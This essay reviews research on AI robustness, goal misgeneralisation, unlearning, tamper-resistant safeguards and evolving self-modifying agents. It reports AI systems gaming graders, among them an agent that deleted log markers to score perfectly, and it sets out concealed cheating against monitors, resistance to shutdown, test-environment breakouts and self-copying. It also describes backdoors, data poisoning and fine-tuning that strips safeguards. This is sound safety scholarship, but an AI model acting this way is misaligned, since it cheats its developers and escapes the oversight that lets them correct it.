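*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes the highly structured interior of such systems and their robust yet fragile behaviour as "inevitably intertwined". But how fragile a system becomes depends partly on how finely its designer tunes it. Carlson and Doyle suggest accepting a lower yield to protect against flaws. Newman and Girvan (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that a design chosen to avoid total ruin is more robust than one chosen for the best average, even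 if nobody makes a mistake in building it.

Dividing control among several parties can have a similar effect. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among separate owners, who each manage their part for their own benefit. As the number of owners grows, the firebreaks follow the expected lightning less closely. With a moderate number, the forest copes well with the expected lightning and is not very fragile when the pattern changes, partly because neighbours end up cooperating. This is a point in favour of self-organisation, although the owners are players in a simple game, not parts of a learned network.

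The argument applies to learned systems when training prepares them for particular disturbances and that protection uses up something they need elsewhere. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed such a trade-off in large networks with linear dynamics, which cannot be both highly robust to changed weights and highly efficient at passing on signals. Neural networks are not linear, but the classifiers that lost robustness to attacks as they gained robustness to changed weights seem to fit the pattern. Adversarial training can also make a network more sensitive to some kinds of ordinary noise. When Xu and colleagues scored how closely networks' accuracy on noisy images matched people's, a standard image classifier scored 72 and an adversarially trained version scored 52.

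The argument applies only to a network that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. The original transformers had not reached that point, because adding automata improved their performance on ordinary, attacked and unfamiliar images together. It is also unclear whether training an automaton to repair missing cells makes it easier for altered cells to hijack. Testing this would require running the same attack on automata trained with and without damage.

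## When robustness preserves the wrong behaviour

The more reliably a system returns to what it has learned, the harder it is to correct a mistake in its training. If the picture used to train a lizard automaton had mistakenly shown five legs, the automaton would grow five legs, and it would regrow the extra one if somebody cut it off. Self-repair in language models raises the same worry when engineers try to remove a part that serves a dangerous ability, because other parts may compensate for the loss.

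### Skills that outlast the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the best-known demonstration that a system can keep its skills in a new setting and still do the wrong thing. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

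Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. This can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal. In one example, an agent was correctly rewarded for getting a coin but learned to go right instead, which earned exactly as much during training and was apparently easier to learn.

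More varied training helps. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But an agent that searched a maze for cheese needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues first trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tried larger and larger areas around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

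Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes, and an agent scores 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at this agent, which fails almost everywhere once the cheese moves. They propose training on regret instead, the gap between the agent's score V in a maze m and the best possible score there:

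$$G(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', m) - V(\pi, m)$$

Here π is the agent's way of acting. In the ten unusual mazes, the agent that goes to the corner has a regret of up to 1. A second program searches for the mazes with the highest regret and trains the agent on those, so the rare cases become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best score under any mix of the available mazes.

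The difference between average and worst-case robustness also applies to goals. The proof assumes that training can produce the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them, which is hard to arrange outside a grid world. Current methods also find the worst mazes only approximately. In the experiments, agents trained this way misgeneralised less than ordinary agents, but some still misgeneralised.

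In an older experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Language models show a related weakness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language-model agents in a grid world where they had to fetch a key to open a door. The agents always succeeded, but goal-like objects with no function also influenced their behaviour. The paper conjectures that the models associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions do not always override this association.

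### Behaviour that survives later training

Developers usually try to correct a language model by fine-tuning it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory compares a model to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If a model has learned from datasets of sizes |D₁| and |D₂|, a small amount of new training moves its outputs away from each by distances Δ₁ and Δ₂ that roughly satisfy

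$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 = |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

When a model has 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, its outputs move 10,000 times as far from the safety data. The theory assumes the data are distributed in a certain way, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs testing.

In their first experiment, they saved copies of three Llama models at several points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The second direction gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.2320 against 0.2327). They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. However, the two directions used different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

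The second experiment is stronger evidence. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 and 7 billion weights on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A model reverts to its pretrained behaviour only when somebody trains it further, so that behaviour is not an attractor in the strict sense.

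*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It argues that reversion comes mostly from examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have produced. If so, developers could look for such examples before fine-tuning.

Some hidden behaviours also outlast safety training. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to deceive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data to instil four kinds of unwanted behaviour. Three survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but compliance with harmful requests did not, contrary to what the work on sleeper agents had led people to expect.

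Safety training can also remove a behaviour in the situations people test but leave it in others. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers let models learn to cheat on real coding tasks. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but were still misaligned when they worked as agents.

Hochberg's own model explains how a penalty can produce this kind of result. Suppose a monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and any cheating it detects earns no reward. Cheating costs the agent k, and concealing it costs c more. With a reward of 1, the two kinds of cheating pay

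$$u_O = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_K = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

If d_O = 0.9, d_K = 0.3, c = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the payoff is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.55 for concealed cheating. On a task the agent cannot solve honestly, giving up has a payoff of 0, so training favours concealment. The monitor then detects less cheating, and the developer thinks the problem is solved. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make its payoff negative. Removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that makes it possible, lowers the payoff of concealed cheating to −0.15 whether or not the monitor detects it.

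The model is deliberately simple, but Ward and colleagues saw something similar. When they penalised the cheating their monitor could detect, their model switched to a kind the monitor missed.

Other unwanted behaviour is easy to remove. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned such models again on examples of good behaviour, pairing each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sources of good behaviour. Misalignment was low afterwards in most cases, whether or not the two sources were related. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples realigned a model almost at once, but traced much of this effect to differences in answer length. With lengths matched, the researchers could misalign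 models, realign them and misalign them again.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that bad behaviour is especially durable. Brief fine-tuning seems able to reverse the changes, good or bad, that earlier brief fine-tuning produced. Behaviour learned in pretraining has usually lasted longer. This fits the theory of elasticity, although the planted behaviours that survived came from only a small share of the pretraining data.

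### Removed knowledge that returns

Unlearning methods aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by fine-tuning it to do badly on a chosen subject. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used three such methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. Nearly all of the lost performance returned after only 200 further steps of fine-tuning. The study's own method held up best when the further fine-tuning used unrelated encyclopedia articles, but not when it used text on related subjects.

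*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether models that recover unlearned facts are simply learning them again. It fine-tuned models on 10% or 30% of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on the rest. Much of the remaining knowledge came back too, so it must still have been in the weights. In most models, the unlearning methods had left the knowledge in place and mainly strengthened influences that work against the right answer. Even harmless fine-tuning brought some of the knowledge back in most models.

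*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that a model after unlearning should be compared with one that never saw the material. A model that never saw it should not start answering questions about it after fine-tuning on something else, but models after unlearning tend to.

Newer methods have reduced the problem without solving it. *BLADE* (2026) did far better than its competitors at removing facts in one set of tests, but its results got worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on those facts again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that reduces how much removed knowledge returns after retraining, and corrects a misleading way of measuring it. Suppose retraining raises one model's accuracy on the removed subject from 30% to 60%, and another's from 45% to 65%. The second model's accuracy rises less but ends higher. The study therefore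 compared models that started with the same accuracy, and the new method still did better.

### Making safeguards last

Developers want safeguards, such as a refusal to help with weapons, to have the same persistence that makes bad behaviour hard to remove. Such persistence matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify.

Few safeguards have so far withstood tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open models, some of them specially hardened. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only tampering that left the model with at least 90% of its general ability. Every model reached a score above 0.74. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, but smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

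One of the hardened models was trained with TAR, which simulates an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards, then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguards survive. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 without TAR. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack. The defences sometimes worked well against that attack, but neither withstood the full version. Defences therefore need testing against attackers who adapt to them, as defences for image classifiers do.

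Leaving knowledge out of a model works better than suppressing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text. Models with safeguards added after training resisted less than a tenth as much. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, presumably because there was little to recover.

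But the filtered models could still use hazardous knowledge when somebody supplied it, and they answered questions well with the relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by combining filtering with a method that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering is also better suited to removing knowledge than tendencies. It can leave out most papers on a virus, but a model could learn a tendency such as flattery from almost any conversation in the training data.

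For tendencies, one can train the model to recover from bad behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers, then tried several ways to stop the cheating. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of GRPO that starts some answers partway through a recorded example of cheating and rewards the model for getting back to the right answer. This resembles training an automaton on damaged lizard patterns, since the model practises returning from bad states it would otherwise rarely visit.

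The table shows how often a hint turned a right answer into the suggested wrong one, followed by accuracy without hints, both in per cent.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to cheat | 70.3; 45.5 | 71.9; 46.8 |
| Then fine-tuned on honest answers | 5.9; 57.2 | 3.9; 47.4 |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 6.6; 56.1 | 74.8; 25.1 |
| Then PEARL | 2.0; 58.7 | 1.6; 49.7 |

He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, either on examples of cheating or on unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings, cheating returned least after PEARL. The exception was the small Qwen model, where the effects of ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers lasted better when the model was heavily retrained to cheat. The method does not require the behaviour it preserves to be good. If the reward favoured the suggested answer, the same training should teach a model to return to cheating.

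Another method prepares a model for fine-tuning that has not happened yet. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider every model whose outputs stay within a certain average distance of the current one, and train for the lowest reward that any of them would earn. The worst of these neighbours is one that gives the current model's bad answers more often. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, the objective reduces to

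$$J = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\lambda}\bigr]$$

where r is the reward for an answer, the average is over the model's answers to a prompt, and a smaller λ makes low rewards count for more. Suppose one model always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8. But with λ = 0.2, it scores only about 0.32 and the first scores 0.7, so training prefers the consistent model.

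Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics, then fine-tuned it to write code. With ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. With their method at the best λ, it fell only to 64.5%, and the model learned to code about equally well. Their method also helped models that had learned to refuse harmful requests keep more of their refusals through fine-tuning on instructions and school maths. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to GRPO also helped preserve refusals, but less.

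The protection covers only models near the original. In the tests, most ordinary fine-tuning stayed inside that region, and models that went well outside it stopped being useful. But the tests mainly covered ordinary fine-tuning rather than deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. The method also preserves whatever earned a high reward, so if the reward was mistaken, the resulting bad behaviour would be harder to train away.

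### The same change from two sources

A safe system should resist changes from people with no right to make them and accept changes from its developers. Let F(θ) describe the protected behaviour of a model with weights θ, and let Δ be a change to the weights. The two requirements are

$$F(\theta + \Delta) = F(\theta) \;\text{ for } \Delta \in U, \qquad F(\theta + \Delta) = F_{\text{new}} \;\text{ for } \Delta \in A$$

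where U contains the unauthorised changes, A the authorised ones, and F_new is the behaviour the developers want instead. If one change belongs to both sets, no choice of weights can meet both requirements, because adding the same numbers to the same weights always gives the same model.

Suppose a model refuses to answer harmless questions about vaccines, and its developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of helpful answers. A stranger with the same weights, examples and training program could make exactly the same change. Whether the change is authorised depends on who made it, which the weights don't record.

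Robustness often leaves room for the changes developers want, because a model can resist change in one respect and still learn in another. When Sabbaghi and colleagues taught their model to code, it kept most of its mathematical ability. The conflict arises when developers want to alter the protected behaviour itself. Making that behaviour harder to change does not resolve the conflict, because it slows down developers as well as attackers. A safeguard that takes 10,000 steps to remove would stop outsiders who can run only a few hundred, but not a well-funded attacker.

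Unlike strangers, developers can keep a copy of the model from before they hardened it, so they can correct that copy and harden it again. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that a provider that controls its model can similarly repeat the removal of knowledge after each round of fine-tuning, using little compute. Neither approach can correct copies that other people have already downloaded.

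### Controlling who can make changes

The most direct answer is to use controls outside the model to limit who can change it. A company that keeps its weights private can decide who may fine-tune them, check the data and test the result. The model can stay easy to correct as long as the weights do not leak. Hossain and colleagues note that providers of open-weight models lose this control once they release the weights, so they have to build in any protection beforehand. Access control also does not prevent honest mistakes, since a customer with permission to fine-tune a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

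Developers could also keep some parts of a model easy to change and leave sensitive abilities out of the rest. With gradient routing, for example, a developer could confine virology to one module and release the model only without that module. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database that a filtered model can access only for trusted users. In both cases, the developer controls the dangerous part by withholding it, so the rest of the model does not need a way to distinguish authorised changes. But this suits abilities better than safeguards. A refusal mechanism works only if it is in the released model, and putting it in a separate part would make it easier to find and delete.

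Developers can also train a model to be corrigible, so that it accepts correction and shutdown. Corrigibility matters when a model's actions could interfere with a correction, for instance by misleading the people who test it or disabling a shutdown mechanism. It does not settle the conflict over the weights, since gradient descent changes a model whether or not it is corrigible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) connects this danger with goal misgeneralisation. If people can stop an agent before it reaches its goal, the agent has an incentive to prevent that. This incentive comes from the goal the agent learned, so a harmless goal in the training instructions offers no protection if the agent learned a different one. Langosco and colleagues had also warned that highly advanced systems with the wrong goal might prevent their operators from shutting them down.

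Corrigibility can misgeneralise too. Suppose the order to stop always comes after an agent has finished its task in training. "Stop when told to" and "stop when the task is done" then earn the same reward, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. To separate the two, training would have to include orders that interrupt valuable work, and even then it could miss the situation that matters. Later fine-tuning could also weaken corrigibility, as it weakens refusals.

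In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported tests in which several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. This need not reflect a drive to keep running, because strong training to finish tasks could produce the same behaviour.

More recent evidence also points to persistence at tasks. Hochberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems while looking for answers. OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up, "even when the tasks appeared impossible to solve". It has since begun expanding its automated graders to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Hochberg's model, a reward for honestly reporting an impossible task works only if it exceeds the reward for concealed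 cheating, which was 0.55 in the example above.

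## Evolving AI systems and the control of selection

A badly chosen reward affects one agent at a time, and developers can retrain that agent. But if agents produce altered copies of themselves, any trait that helps them leave more copies can spread through the population, even if nobody wanted it. Some research systems already improve coding agents this way, with people controlling the selection. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how long people will keep that control.

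### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolution needs a population whose members copy themselves or are copied. The members have to differ, their copies have to inherit the differences, and some of the differences have to affect how many copies each member leaves. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions in 1970, and they don't require DNA. Suppose half the programs in a population leave three exact copies each and the other half leave two. The first kind will make up 60% of the next generation and 98% of the tenth.

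These conditions do not specify who or what decides which programs leave more copies. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, describes a breeder scenario, in which people choose the measure of fitness and control reproduction. It distinguishes this from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and whatever survives and copies itself is fit.

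The evolutionary algorithms that produce robot gaits and network weights work like selective breeding. The best-known digital ecosystem is Tierra, which Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid copying. Programs became shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy, and some became parasites that ran other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* adds that parasites on these parasites and programs with immunity then evolved, none of which Ray had specified.

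### A breeder gets what the score rewards

Choosing the measure of fitness does not guarantee the intended result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolved systems scored well in ways their designers had not foreseen. In one, researchers bred simulated creatures to jump and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. The researchers then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked up their foot as they toppled and scored well without jumping.

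In another case, a program's fitness depended on how well its output matched target outputs stored in text files. One program deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare outputs against and gave perfect scores to that program and its rivals.

A more worrying case comes from Avida, a successor to Tierra. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida's organisms as programs that copy themselves one instruction at a time and mutate through copying errors. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received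 them.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the live population and deleting any program that suddenly copied itself faster than its ancestors. Selection alone had produced behaviour that looked harmless in the test and was different outside it, without the programs having any awareness of being tested.

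### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the code evolves.

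The process starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. For example, if an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring, an agent with a score of 50% and four offspring would have a weight of 0.1, while an agent with a score of 30% and no offspring would have a weight of 0.3.

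The parent reads the records of its attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The resulting agent takes a coding test that begins with 10 tasks and gets longer if the agent does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents can be useful because a poor agent can have good descendants, as in MAP-Elites. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, included two that scored worse than their parents.

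After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress was slower without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes. The best agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose among them.

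These improvements carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also had the system work on a safety problem, language models that falsely claim to have used a tool. Their scoring method used special markers in the agents' logs to detect such claims. One agent was told to leave the markers alone but removed them, so the detector found no false claims and the agent got a perfect score. The researchers could trace what it had done because the archive keeps every version of the code, but they could not have seen it from the score alone.

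The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

### When the evaluator evolves too

A fixed benchmark has fixed weaknesses that evolving agents can exploit, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

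Their search chooses parents by a method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work as the Darwin version. It judges an agent by the pooled success rate of the agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C}$$

where S and F count the successes and failures in the family that starts with agent a. Suppose one agent solved 5 of 10 tasks but its descendants solved only 10 of 40, while another solved 3 of 10 and its descendants 27 of 40. The first family's rate is 30% and the second's is 60%, so the search is more likely to build on the second agent, although it is the worse of the two.

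The search chooses the best single agent using a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, which the true rate should exceed with 95% probability. An agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimate of about 0.64, and one with 80 in 100 gets 0.73. The search chooses the second agent because its record is less likely to be due to luck.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while rival evaluators evolve. At the end of the epoch, a rival can replace the current evaluator only if it beats a cautious estimate of that evaluator's performance on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that agents do not keep scores from a more lenient one.

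If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy Q is within η of the truth, choosing the highest estimate ensures that

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. This limits drift at each step, but only on the fixed examples. If those examples don't include a certain trick, an evaluator that fails to detect it can still be selected.

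Iacob and colleagues tested the method on DeepSWE, a newer collection of long software tasks. Coding agents earned credit for passing the benchmark's tests and for writing patches that an evolving code reviewer approved. The comparison search kept its evaluation fixed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and the table shows the percentage of unseen tasks solved at three levels of effort.

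| Reasoning effort | Starting model | Fixed evaluation | Evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 112, which suggests about 112 attempts per score. If so, the evolving reviewer led by eight attempts at low effort, and much of that lead could be luck. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the search also cost less.

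For scientific papers, the only evidence of quality is whether other AI reviewers accepted them. The next table shows the percentage of papers by each search's best writing agent that each of four reviewers accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed evaluation | Writer from evolving evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 1 | 5 |
| From an earlier self-improvement system | 12 | 40 |
| From the fixed-evaluation search | 64 | 86 |
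| From the evolving-evaluation search | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

The second writer did better with every reviewer, although its search used about five times as much computation. (With similar computation, the average was 38.8%.) But one reviewer found the same writer's papers acceptable 5% of the time, while another found them acceptable 86% of the time. The scores show that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, and no human reviewed its papers.

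The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search was also biased, accepting AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI-written ones, although human reviewers had accepted half of the human papers. However, the reward did not depend on the quality of the rejected AI-written papers, and equal acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two sets of papers are equally good.

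An evolving evaluator makes it harder for agents to keep exploiting one judge's blind spot. People no longer set the score directly, but they still choose the examples used to test the judges and the rule for replacing judges. Iacob and colleagues' system is therefore still a form of breeding, though people control selection less directly.

### The case that evolution favours selfish AI

The current dispute began with Dan Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, since there are many of them, they differ, and people copy the successful ones. In his account, the selection comes from competition between companies and between countries, which pushes people to hand over more decisions to AI systems and to adopt the most effective ones. He expected the most effective systems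 to be deceptive and to seek power.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines a selfish trait as one that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI has a selfish motive. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors would be selfish in this sense.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody chooses the criteria. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did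 not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition does not change this as long as customers and regulators demand safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. But they accept that AI has many more uses than aircraft, and so more ways to fail, and that developers understand much less of how it works. They also point out that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill.

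Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Breeders have mostly selected for traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which have little to do with whether they can control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system evade control. AI could also become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's own institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but still manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could evolve much faster than living things because it can inherit what it learns and deliberately improve itself.

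Müller and colleagues argue chiefly that imperfect control selects for AI systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders delete 99% of ordinary copies of a self-replicating agent in each round but only 50% of a resistant variant, which starts as one copy in a million. If both reproduce equally fast, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises 50-fold each round, and after four rounds resistant copies outnumber ordinary ones by about six to one. Müller and colleagues therefore want central human control of AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete" according to the institute's account.

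The argument establishes less than that. If each copy makes b new copies per round and a share s of them survives, the variant spreads only if

$$b\,s > 1$$

With 50% deletion, a variant that makes 1.8 copies per round will outnumber the ordinary kind and still die out. Control therefore has to be good enough to stop the best variant that ever appears, but it need not be perfect. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. But nobody knows in advance how good the best variant will be, and more copies and rounds give better variants more chances to appear.

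### Boudry's reply and the authors' answer

Boudry set out his objections in an essay, then condensed them into a *PNAS* commentary published in July 2026. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that largely decide which of its agents reproduce, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild. Zhang and colleagues' description of the system supports him, although the agent that removed the markers shows that breeders can keep control of reproduction while losing control of what they select for.

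Müller and colleagues also object that nobody has central control over open-weight models, whose users may select for addictiveness or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people without a common plan is still breeding, as it was with dogs, and that users' differing tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. When somebody breeds a harmful system on purpose, Boudry attributes the harm to that person's intentions. This is a fair point about the cause, but it does not reduce the harm to the victims.

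Boudry argues that models produce deceptive text because they continue stories in which deception makes sense, and that deception lowers their fitness because developers retrain models that deceive. But retraining works only against the deception that developers notice. In Avida, Ofria deleted every fast-copying program that his test caught, and ended up with programs that hid their speed from the test. Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up gradually over many generations without the systems' designers managing to stop it. Avida provides an example of such a build-up, though a limited one. Its programs copied themselves, so it is better evidence about controlling an ecosystem than about breeding.

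Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models spread to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

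In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this principle ignores the benefits people lose by holding a technology back, as he thinks happened with nuclear energy. He accepts that judging by outward behaviour is risky, but notes that animal breeders relied on it alone for thousands of years. Breeding is a weaker precedent than it seems, because an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which breeders did not have to worry about with dogs.

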